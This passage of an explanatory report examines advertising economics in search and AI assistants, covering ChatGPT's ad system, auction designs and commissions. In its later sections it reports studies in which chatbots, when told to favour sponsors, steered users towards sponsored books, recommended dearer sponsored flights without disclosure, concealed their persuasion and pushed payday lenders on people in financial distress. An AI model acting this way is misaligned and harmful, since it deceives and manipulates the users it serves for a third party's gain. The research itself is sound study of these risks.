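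Vocabulary became less varied in the results of all the search engines, which the researchers took as a sign that overall quality may not have improved. This measure is crude because any text repeats more of its words as it gets longer, so a thorough review can score worse than a superficial one.

This study wasn't designed to test whether advertising ruined Google, though people often cite it as proof. The researchers left out the ads on the results pages, and all three commercial engines sell ads, so there was no ad-free engine facing the same spam to compare them with. ChatNoir can't serve as that comparison because nobody designs spam to fool a research engine. The measurements also start in 2022, so they can't show whether search was better before then. The commissions go to the websites, not to the search engine. Google, which the court found to be a monopolist, returned less spam than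 its smaller rival Bing. The results fit a long contest between search engines and spammers at least as well as they fit a decline driven by ads.

### How many ads people will put up with

A company can test the effect of ads directly by showing different amounts to randomly chosen users. The difficulty is that people take a long time to react. Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, who worked at Google, described the problem in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015). A simplified form of the revenue formula they used is

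revenue = users × searches per user × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click

If Google shows more ads, the third term rises at once and a short experiment shows a gain. Over the following months, people who keep seeing irrelevant ads learn to ignore them, and clicks per ad fall. Hohnhold and colleagues called this ads blindness and measured it by showing one group more ads than another for a long period, then showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned. They found that people clicked less if earlier ads had been irrelevant or had led to poor pages, and more if those ads had been good.

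Based on these measurements, Google halved the ad load on its mobile search. It estimated that the change would cost no revenue in the long run, because people would respond so well to fewer and better ads. Short experiments had therefore been leading Google to show more ads than was in its own interest. This is good evidence that self-interest can lead a company to show fewer ads, although only down to the level that earns the most. Hohnhold and colleagues didn't ask what number of ads would have been best for users.

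In a longer experiment at the internet radio service Pandora, Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov (2018) assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of audio advertising for 21 months. The heaviest level had more than twice as many ads as the lightest. Each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2%, and the decline was nearly linear. The full effect was three times what a one-month experiment would have found.

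An AI provider that relied on a one-month test could harm its users by showing too many ads. In the ad-load example from the previous section, the most profitable share of answers with ads was 52% when k, the strength with which ads drive people away, was 0.2. A provider that measured only a third of this effect would put ads on 74% of answers. Users would see about 40% more ads, but the provider's lifetime profit per user would fall by only 7%, so it might never notice the error.

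Even the full effect at Pandora was fairly small. If a station plays four ads an hour, adding a fifth raises ads per hour by 25% and reduces listening by about 2%, so the station still plays 22% more ads in total. Unless advertisers pay much less per ad when there are more, the lost listening gives Pandora little reason to limit ads. Pandora also pays royalties on the songs it plays, so it saves money when people listen less, much as an AI provider saves computing costs when free users ask fewer questions.

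Heavier advertising also led more people, particularly older listeners, to buy Pandora's ad-free subscription, as the theory of versioning predicts. A service with both ads and subscriptions can therefore profit from ads that drive users off the free version, provided enough of them subscribe instead of leaving.

### Why people stay with Google

Google's 2020 study implies that many people would keep using a worse search engine. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, a field experiment with American desktop users. They required some Google users to choose a search engine, which removed the effort of finding the setting. Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, so the inconvenience of switching explains very little of why people stay with Google.

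Allcott and colleagues paid other Google users to try Bing for two weeks. Among those who accepted, opinions of Bing improved, and 33% preferred to keep using it when the payments ended. The researchers also changed the default from Google to Bing for another group. Many never changed it back, which the researchers attribute to inattention. They estimate that Bing's share would be 15 percentage points higher if people had accurate beliefs about its quality and no obstacles to choosing it.

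Some of the experiment's results also support Google. Two thirds of the people who gave Bing a proper try wanted to go back, which could mean that Google is better or that they were used to it. Removing all the obstacles would also bring an estimated benefit of only about $6 per person a year. But a user who never tries a rival can't notice that it has caught up, so a company with many such users risks less by letting its own quality slip. The experiment gives little support to choice screens as a remedy and much more to proposals that get people to try another engine.

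### What applies to AI assistants

AI assistants face more competition than Google did. No assistant has 90% of the market, and four in five users in Zou's survey had tried a second one. Allcott and colleagues' reasoning implies that these users are harder to exploit than people who have only ever used Google. This protection could weaken if most people come to use whichever assistant is already on their phone, which is presumably why Mehta's limits on Google's contracts include AI apps.

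Costs, however, give an AI provider more reason to lower quality than Google had. Google's gross margins on search and related services were between 76% and 82% a year from 2014 to 2021, so it had little to gain by producing each page of results more cheaply. An AI provider spends a far larger share of its revenue on delivering answers. If it found, as Google did in 2020, that worse quality would lose it no revenue, it could immediately raise its profit by answering with a smaller model.

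In product-review searches, affiliate sites earned the commissions, and the search engine had at least some reason to rank the worst of them lower. An assistant that takes a commission on purchases has both roles, since it chooses which products to recommend and earns money when the user buys one.

The experience with ads blindness may be the hardest to apply to AI answers. Google halved its mobile ads because people had learned to skip them, which they could do because the ads were separate from the results. Readers can't skip a native ad this way, because the model writes it into the answer. People who distrusted such answers would have to distrust all of them or stop using the product, and people who didn't notice the advertising would do neither. The small hidden factor that Brin and Page feared would also be harder to detect in a single paragraph of advice than in a list of ten links,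 where readers can at least see the lower-ranked results.

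## How advertising in AI assistants works

ChatGPT's ads appear in a labelled box below the answer, where users can skip them much as they skip ads in search results. OpenAI says advertisers can't influence the answers, and it runs the ad system separately from the model that writes them. But the company still decides how the product encourages people to keep talking, which chats it uses for targeting and how much of the screen it sells.

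### From "last resort" to 89 countries

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads "a last resort" in May 2024, as quoted in Windpress' *AI enters the auction* (2026). The marketing blog Growl reports that by October 2025 he was saying Instagram had changed his mind. That December he issued an internal "code red" that halted work on advertising, but PPC Land reported that OpenAI confirmed its advertising plans just six weeks later, on January 16, 2026. It began showing ads to some US users on February 9. The first advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000.

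OpenAI's ad business had passed a run rate of $100 million by March 26 and reached $1 billion by August 31, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI had also started selling ads in eight more countries, and it added 31 European ones in late August. Its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on October 21, put the total at 89 countries and reported that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave a figure of 20,000 advertisers for late August, but the October figure may include those who advertised on ChatGPT once and stopped.

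OpenAI still has more ad space than it can sell. In early November it signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic, two companies whose software places ads on many websites, to fill the unsold space (The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*). OpenAI continues to choose which ads appear and where, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026). The unsold space suggests that users see few ads partly because few suitable ones are available. If so, users could see more ads as more advertisers join, even if OpenAI's rules don't change.

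An ad run rate of $1 billion is about 2% of OpenAI's total. That is roughly a dollar a year for each of the billion or so people who don't pay, or about eight cents a month. At the hypothetical prices in the first section, eight cents covers around 23 short questions. The average is higher among people who can see ads, since only about 40 countries had them in August. Even so, ads would have to bring in much more per person to pay for heavy use of the free plan.

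### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

In October 2026 OpenAI described how its system selects ads, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the process. For example, someone planning a camping trip might ask which tent would suit a family of four.

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
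2. It uses these to search an index for ads that roughly match, perhaps for tents, sleeping bags and campsites.
3. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
4. Filters remove ads that are irrelevant, break a policy, target other people, have used up their budget or duplicate another ad.
5. An auction decides which of the remaining ads appear, where they go and what the advertisers pay.
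6. A last check drops any ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. The others appear below the answer, each with a neutral introduction written by another model.

The language model considers several turns of the conversation (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). A mention of a baby ten messages earlier could therefore affect which tent ad the user sees.

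OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, describes a second-price auction weighted by relevance and suggests an initial maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. This resembles Google's auction for search ads. If the system multiplies bid by relevance, a camping shop that bids $3 and scores 0.8 beats a credit card company that bids $5 and scores 0.3, and pays about $1.88 per click, the minimum needed to win. Weighting by relevance gives advertisers with useful ads an advantage over richer ones, but OpenAI could also raise prices by adjusting the scores, as Google did.

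Advertisers have less control in AI assistants than in search. They can describe the conversations they want their ads to appear in, but these "context hints" don't guarantee a placement. OpenAI can also rewrite their headlines, resize their images and change the page an ad leads to, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026).

### The terms for users

ChatGPT shows ads only on the Free plan and Go, the cheapest subscription. In its February announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it would not show ads to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Users can dismiss ads, delete their ad data and turn off personalisation.

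People on the Free plan can refuse ads if they accept fewer free messages each day. Under the February terms, Go subscribers could avoid ads only by upgrading. Some reduction in free messages makes sense, because a user who refuses ads brings in less money. But if users lose much more value than their ads would have earned, the reduction works like the damaged products described earlier and pushes people towards ads or a more expensive plan. On the average figures above, the lost ad revenue would justify taking away less than one short question a day. The justified cut would be larger for American users, whose ads are probably worth considerably more than average.

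The exclusions depend on how well OpenAI can recognise a sensitive conversation or a young user. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* questions whether a model can reliably pick out sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. Someone who asks for a cheap hotel near a hospital may be on business or visiting a dying parent. OpenAI's protection for minors relies on account information, but by May its US advertisers could also reach people who weren't logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*.

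After six weeks of ads, OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that few users dismissed the ads. In August it said these measures had remained strong. It published no figures with either statement, and six weeks may be too short to show the full effect. At Pandora, the full effect of extra ads was three times what a one-month test would have found.

### What the separation leaves open

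If the system works as OpenAI describes, a tent maker can't pay ChatGPT to recommend its tent or leave out a bad review, and a slow ad server can't delay the answer. These are protections against the hidden bias that Brin and Page feared in search engines. Outsiders can partly check them by asking the same questions on accounts with and without ads, but this wouldn't detect a bias that affected both accounts equally.

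However, OpenAI can train the answering model with revenue in mind even if it keeps ads out of the model's input. Each reply creates another place for an ad, so long conversations are worth more than short ones. Suppose the company tests two versions of ChatGPT, and one ends more answers with an inviting follow-up question. People send more messages to that version, so OpenAI adopts it, and ad revenue rises even though the advertising staff had no role in changing the model. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has chosen a model for this reason, and it would have reason to prefer the more popular version even if ChatGPT carried no ads.

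Advertising can also change the rest of the product. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced image ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating a picture. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, described the format as bringing advertising to the processing time between prompts. OpenAI labels these ads and keeps them out of the finished picture. A company that earns money from ads shown during the wait has less reason to shorten it, at least for users who don't pay.

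When personalisation is on, OpenAI can use past chats to choose an ad, which is a concern because people tell an assistant things they wouldn't type into a search box. Advertisers don't see the chats and receive only totals for views and clicks. Many of them install OpenAI's tracking tools, which report to OpenAI what people do on their sites after seeing an ad. Advertisers can also use a click to guess what someone was discussing. For example, an advertiser can write an ad for people discussing debt, give its link a distinctive tag and assume that anyone who arrives through it was probably discussing debt. OpenAI matches ads to chats loosely, so the guess will sometimes be wrong, and the company says it has safeguards against very narrow targeting.

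The day after the launch, the journalist John Battelle pointed out in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) that OpenAI had promised independent answers but reserved the right to add "additional formats, objectives and buying models". OpenAI has since used that right several times. ChatGPT now also shows product carousels, and its own system decides when to use them, Digiday reported. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the business. Such an agent would presumably promote that business, so the promise of independent answers matters less once the user is talking to it. OpenAI also plans "more native ways" for businesses to reach people.

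An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Digiday that user trust and value to advertisers are often incompatible. Google's decision to halve its mobile ads showed that this is too pessimistic as a general rule.

### Bidding to be written into the answer

Researchers have also designed auctions for ads inside the answer. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), Paul Dütting and colleagues described an auction in which each advertiser has its own language model and bids for influence over the next token. If a hotel chain and an airline both wanted to appear in the same travel advice, each would shift the wording towards its own version, and the higher bidder would shift it more.

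Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken proposed a different mechanism, called MOSAIC, in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024). It works on whole answers. The provider generates several candidate answers, and each advertiser states what each candidate would be worth to it. The mechanism then draws one at random, with better odds for candidates that advertisers value. The aim is to maximise

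expected value to advertisers − τ × distance from the original model

The distance, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved from those of the model without ads. The number τ sets the penalty for moving them. If p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y and v(y) is its total value to advertisers, the best new probability is proportional to

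p₀(y) × exp(v(y) / τ)

Suppose the model has three possible answers to a question about taking up running, and a shoe company is the only bidder. The company would pay nothing for an answer without its brand, two cents for a brief mention and three cents for a strong recommendation.

| Answer | Probability without ads | With τ = 10 | With τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the brand | 60% | 54% | 12% |
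| Brief mention | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Strong recommendation | 10% | 12% | 42% |

A high τ leaves the answers almost unchanged, while a low τ makes a strong recommendation four times as likely. An advertiser's payment depends on how its stated values changed the odds, and Soumalias and colleagues designed the payments so that advertisers never gain by exaggerating those values. The mechanism doesn't require retraining the model, but generating several candidates for each answer makes inference more expensive.

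MOSAIC protects quality only by keeping answers close to what the original model would have written. If that model often praises a mediocre shoe, praising it a little more often carries almost no penalty. The answer that would help the user most gets no special protection if the original model rarely gives it. Users don't bid, and the provider chooses τ, so a provider short of money could lower it without anyone outside noticing. In the terms of the earlier ad-load example, that would be a hidden cut in quality. OpenAI's design avoids this problem because users can see how many ads it shows.

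### What other providers have chosen

Google has put ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on many of its search pages, since October 2024. The ads can appear above, below or inside the summary. In May 2025, Google began testing ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. It already had a large stock of search ads to use. In 2025 it told investors that AI Overviews earned about as much from ads as ordinary results did. If so, replacing links with summaries costs Google little ad revenue. Its Gemini app had no ads in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for any.

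Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. A user who chats about hiking may later see ads for boots. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as religion, health and politics for ads, and at first it excluded users in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. The assistant's answers can stay free of ads, but users elsewhere can keep their conversations out of ad targeting only by avoiding the assistant.

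Microsoft started showing ads in its Bing chatbot in 2023, well before ChatGPT had any. The chatbot's successor, Copilot, shows ads below the answer with a line explaining why they are relevant, much like the introductions to ads in ChatGPT.

Perplexity, an AI search company, tried sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024. The advertiser paid for the question to appear, and Perplexity's model wrote the answer. By February 2026 the company was phasing out ads, and its executives told the Financial Times that ads made users doubt the answers. Perplexity had earned very little from advertising, so it gave up less revenue than a larger provider would have.

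In February 2026, Anthropic promised in *Claude Is a Space to Think* that its assistant would carry no ads or paid product placements. It argued that even ads kept apart from the answers would encourage a company to maximise the time people spend with the product. OpenAI's separation of ads from answers doesn't resolve this concern. Anthropic gives up less revenue by making this promise than OpenAI would, because most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for tokens. Anthropic also said it would explain its reasons if it changed its mind, so the promise isn't permanent.

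### Commissions and agents that shop

A provider can also earn money when a user buys something. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. Merchants paid a fee on each sale, which press reports put at 4% for shops using Shopify's software. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists e-commerce, ads and subscriptions as parts of OpenAI's revenue strategy. OpenAI scaled Instant Checkout back in March 2026 and let merchants use their own checkouts, but the payment feature it began testing in November suggests that it hasn't given up on handling purchases.

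A commission depends on a completed sale, so the provider earns nothing from showing people products they don't want. If every merchant pays the same rate, the provider has little reason to favour one over another at the same price. But it does have reason to favour expensive products, and to favour merchants that pay a commission over those that don't. Suppose one shop sells a tent for $200 and pays a 4% commission, while another sells it for $190 and pays nothing. Recommending the first shop earns the provider $8 and costs the user an extra $10. OpenAI said that products with Instant Checkout got no preference in its results. However, when several merchants sold the same product, offering Instant Checkout was one of the factors that affected how they were ranked.

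Commissions don't always make advice worse. Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani's *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012) models sellers who pay an adviser to recommend their products. A seller with lower costs can afford a higher commission, so the payments can steer customers towards the product that is cheaper to supply. Rules that cap commissions or require their disclosure can remove this benefit. The advisers in the model also care whether the product suits the customer. An AI provider has that motive only to the extent that bad purchases drive users away.

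Agents could make commissions much larger. OpenAI's Dots, its personal agents, can make purchases through accounts the user connects. If a user spent $500 a month through such an agent and OpenAI took 4%, it would earn $20, as much as the user's monthly subscription. Paying for an ad-free plan wouldn't remove the conflict of interest that commissions create. This conflict would also be harder to notice than an ad, because a person who tells an agent to "order more coffee" may never look at the alternatives. Users could check whether the agent chose well if the receipt listed the cheaper offers it found and any commission on the one it chose.

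## What experiments find when an AI's answer serves a sponsor

OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. Most experiments on AI advertising remove this separation by putting an ad inside the answer or telling the model to promote something. Their results show how much influence a provider could sell if it gave up the separation, but not the effect of a labelled box below the answer, which is what ChatGPT's users see today.

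### Where people would rather see an ad

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested where an ad should go in an answer and whether a label changes this. They matched each of 258 conversations with an ad and made four versions of every answer, with the ad at the front, early in the text, late in the text or at the end. The question, the answer and the ad's message stayed the same. A typical answer had 194 words and a typical ad 25.

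People compared the versions two at a time on six questions, such as which read more smoothly and which they preferred overall. The researchers ran every comparison with and without a label marking the ad as sponsored. They collected 18,576 judgments and used them to calculate a score for each of the four positions. The scores add up to 1, so each would be 0.25 if people had no preference.

| Position of the ad | Overall preference, no label | Overall preference, labelled |
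|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early | 0.235 | 0.208 |
| Late | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| End | 0.281 | 0.364 |

When ads had no label, people who had a preference chose an ad late in the answer over one at the very end about 56% of the time. When ads were labeled, they chose the end over the late position about 59% of the time. Both percentages come from the ratio of the two positions' scores, which gives the odds that people chose one over the other. A label may make an ad seem like an interruption rather than part of the advice.

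Ai and colleagues also asked which ad people would click if they had to click one. When the ads had no label, readers liked the late position best, but it scored only 0.199 for clicks, compared with 0.325 for the end. When the ads had a label, the end scored highest on both questions. A labelled ad after the answer therefore suits readers and advertisers fairly well, which supports the layout OpenAI chose. The conflict with readers is sharper for advertisers who pay for views, as ChatGPT's first ones did, because they want people to notice the ad, and readers tended to dislike the positions where it was easiest to notice.

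These are preferences between ads, since nobody compared an answer with an ad to one without. The clicks were hypothetical. Even the ad at the end was part of the answer's text, whereas ChatGPT puts ads in a separate box.

A provider might have AI models judge its ad layouts to save money. Ai and colleagues tested eight leading models, and even the most consistent one gave conflicting judgments on about a quarter of the comparisons when the order of the two versions was swapped. Nearly all the models rated the end as the best place for the ad whether or not it was labelled, so their judgments did not show the effect of labelling found in the human judgments.

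### An assistant that steers shoppers

In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues built an early chatbot that worked personalised ads into its replies. Instructing the model to include ads lowered its scores by only about 2% on some benchmarks, a change that ordinary quality tests would barely show. People who tried the chatbot had trouble spotting the ads. Researchers have since worked on making such ads smoother. In *NaiAD* (2026), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues published 58,999 answers with built-in ads, which developers can use to train models.

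*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on how this affects people's choices. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the displayed books to be sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They did not tell most participants about the sponsorship.

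One group used an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. People who noticed no bias score zero.

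| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

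Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no clear difference to how many people chose a sponsored book, as long as the descriptions stayed neutral. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised that number, and it worked about equally well with all five models. Only 22% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, though those who did could usually tell which books it was promoting. Models told to hide what they were doing persuaded fewer people, but still nearly twice as many chose a sponsored book as with the search page.

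Labels and a warning lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but this could be due to chance. Based on the published margins of error, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The comparison is also slightly weaker because the people who saw labels took part two weeks after those who didn't. These results don't show that labels have no effect, but more than half of the people who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book, so the labels didn't undo the persuasion.

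The models' persuasion tactics may explain this. They praised almost every sponsored book and raised doubts about the unsponsored ones or gave them short, flat descriptions. Users chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the model disparaged the alternatives more. This is only a correlation, because the models decided when to use each tactic. But a label on the sponsored book doesn't disclose that the lukewarm descriptions of its rivals are also part of the ad.

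It is less clear that the steering hurt anyone. At the end, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and hardly at all in the search group. Because people mostly stood by their choices, Salvi and colleagues think the models had convinced them.

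A simpler explanation is that the sponsored books were chosen at random. They were as good as the others on average, so people lost little by taking one. Real sponsors decide for themselves to advertise, and some will pay for attention because their product is expensive or wouldn't sell on its merits. The stakes were also low, as most participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen. People might be harder to steer when choosing a mortgage or a laptop, but nobody has run this experiment with purchases that large.

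### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

Other researchers have tested the models directly, without human participants. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant. The company's instructions suggested, but did not require, favouring a few sponsoring airlines. When a traveller asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored flight or a similar one from another airline at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

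In a second test, the traveller had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor and asked the model to book it. The researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and, if so, whether it left out the price or the sponsorship. The table shows results for five of the models, averaged across richer and poorer travellers. The last two columns cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

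| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Left out the price | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0% | 98% |

No model did well on everything. Claude recommended the expensive flight least often but almost never mentioned that an alternative was sponsored, while Grok did the reverse. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves, and the newer models rarely hid prices. Models left out the sponsorship even though no instruction asked them to conceal it. A company could fix that by adding a label automatically, though it is unclear how much a label would help.

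The models differed most when a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. Their instructions told them to promote payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested these lenders in at most 1% of its replies, while every other model in this test did so in at least 60%. Claude's refusals show that a model can take a commercial instruction and still decline the harmful part, so the other models' results were avoidable.

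The models also treated richer customers worse. On average they recommended the expensive flight to 64% of travellers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests in *Just Ask for a Table* and examined the effect of wealth more closely in GPT-3.5. Raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the company's commission from 1% to 20% changed them by at most 7 points. The model followed the suggestion to favour the sponsors unless the customer looked unable to pay, and didn't weigh the company's profit against the customer's loss.

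One safeguard is to tell the model to put the customer first. Maier and colleagues found that this instruction cut GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A provider that wants its assistant to put customers first therefore has to test each model's behaviour and can't rely on the instruction alone.

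### How solid the numbers are

Maier and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and confirmed the general finding. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. Like Wu and colleagues, they used another AI model as a judge to classify the replies. When three different judges classified the same thousand replies, the share with sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. For undisclosed sponsorship, the share ranged from 5% to 34%. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as their judge, so small differences between models in the last column above may mean little.

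Maier and colleagues measured the payday-loan result by searching the replies for the lenders' names and a few related phrases, so it doesn't depend on a judge. They found matches in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open-weight models and in all 200 from the two OpenAI models. This method also counts replies that warn against a lender. After reading 30 replies, the researchers estimated that such warnings made up less than 2%, but finding none in 30 can't rule out a rate of up to about 10%. Even at that rate, most of the replies would still have promoted the lenders.

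Both studies appeared in the spring of 2026, before today's leading models, which may behave better or worse. GPT-4o's rate seems to have fallen from about 71% to 45% between the two studies. Maier and colleagues think this happened because OpenAI had changed the model it offered under that name.

A model can also favour a sponsor without being told to. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) tested 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled ad for a drug raised the share of responses that chose that drug from 35% to 47.6%, or about one extra response in eight. The models evidently didn't discount the ad as a doctor should. This is a good argument for OpenAI's design, in which the answering model never sees the ad. A provider that let ads into the text its model reads could bias the answers by accident.

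### What a suspicious user can do

Maier and colleagues tried four short additions to the traveller's request. The most effective was a request to put all the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% among the open-weight models and from 53% to zero among the two OpenAI models. Asking the model to ignore any instruction to favour sponsors left about 4% among the open-weight models. Asking it to act as an independent adviser left 20%, because some models seemed to treat this as role-play and kept recommending sponsored flights.

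The paper's title attributes the result to the table, but the request also told the model to choose the cheapest flight. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well, leaving 2.4%. It probably helps to state what matters before the assistant recommends anything. This is easy when choosing between two flights on similar schedules, but much harder when choosing a sofa or a therapist, because the user wants help working out what matters. A table also can't show an option that the assistant has left out.

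Maier and colleagues expect comparison sites to limit the damage, as they did with airfares, since a second opinion from another assistant is easy to get. Salvi and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, because people look for a second opinion when they suspect something, and most participants suspected nothing. Neither remedy helps the person in financial trouble, who may take the loan before comparing anything. Maier and colleagues conclude that only the model's training can protect this user.

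### What OpenAI's trust figures could miss

OpenAI (2026) reported on March 26 that its ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell what it measured, whom it compared or how small a change it could have detected.

An average over all users could easily hide an effect. At the time, about 85% of American ChatGPT users were eligible for ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain*. If ads lowered a trust score by 5 points among a fifth of users and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 1 point, which could be mistaken for normal weekly variation. OpenAI may have avoided this problem by comparing users who get ads with similar users who don't.

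Surveys don't settle whether ads make people trust AI answers less. In an Ipsos poll of 1,085 American adults, 63% agreed that ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less, as Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* reported in February. But most of them hadn't yet seen such ads, and people often mispredict their reactions to things they haven't experienced. Continued use doesn't prove trust either, because some people may stay on a free plan with ads to avoid paying.

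More seriously, trust measures can't detect influence that people don't notice. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' study rated every chatbot more satisfying than the search page, including those told to persuade them. A company that tracked only satisfaction would have seen an improvement while the share of sponsored choices nearly tripled. One would expect trust in ChatGPT to stay the same if its ads were harmless, but also if they influenced its answers without anyone noticing. To distinguish between these possibilities, OpenAI would have to compare what users with and without ads choose and how much they pay.

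### Have ChatGPT's answers changed?

No independent audit appears to have tested whether ChatGPT's answers changed after ads arrived. The published audits examine the ads themselves. Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts to find out who sees ads, and found that lower-income users were more likely to get them, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Three of the researchers discussed the audit in October (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*). If ads ever did make the answers worse, this pattern suggests that poorer users would be affected more.

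SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, ran 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads on roughly a quarter of commercial questions (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* adds that ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63% of the cases where its ad appeared, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. If advertisers were buying citations on a large scale, ChatGPT's figure would probably be higher. But it can't rule out a small bias, because nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they hadn't advertised. For the same reason, Google's higher figure isn't evidence of favouritism. Its advertisers may be better known, or its answers may cite more sources.

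AI answers change for many reasons besides advertising, so comparing them before and after an ad campaign launches wouldn't be enough to show the campaign's effect. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) tracked one brand with the same prompts for five weeks. The share of ChatGPT's answers that mentioned the brand fell from 45% to 20%, while Perplexity's rose from 37% to 62%. If an ad campaign had started a week into the tracking, an auditor might have blamed it for either change.

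A convincing audit would compare companies that start advertising with similar companies that don't, using the same questions about both before and after the campaigns begin. If ChatGPT mentioned the advertisers in 30% of answers before and 36% after, while the other companies went from 30% to 35%, advertising could account for at most about one point of the rise. Unlike a comparison of free and paid accounts, this would also detect a bias that affected every user's answers. Even a simple comparison of two groups takes about 3,800 answers in each to reliably detect a difference between 30% and 33%, and following both groups over time takes more. SE Ranking ran 50,000 prompts, which suggests that outsiders could collect enough data.

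## Training for approval and time spent: flattery and dependence

In the experiments on sponsored answers, chatbots pushed products mostly because they were instructed to. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can develop without such instructions when a provider trains a model to win its users' approval.

### How approval gets into a model

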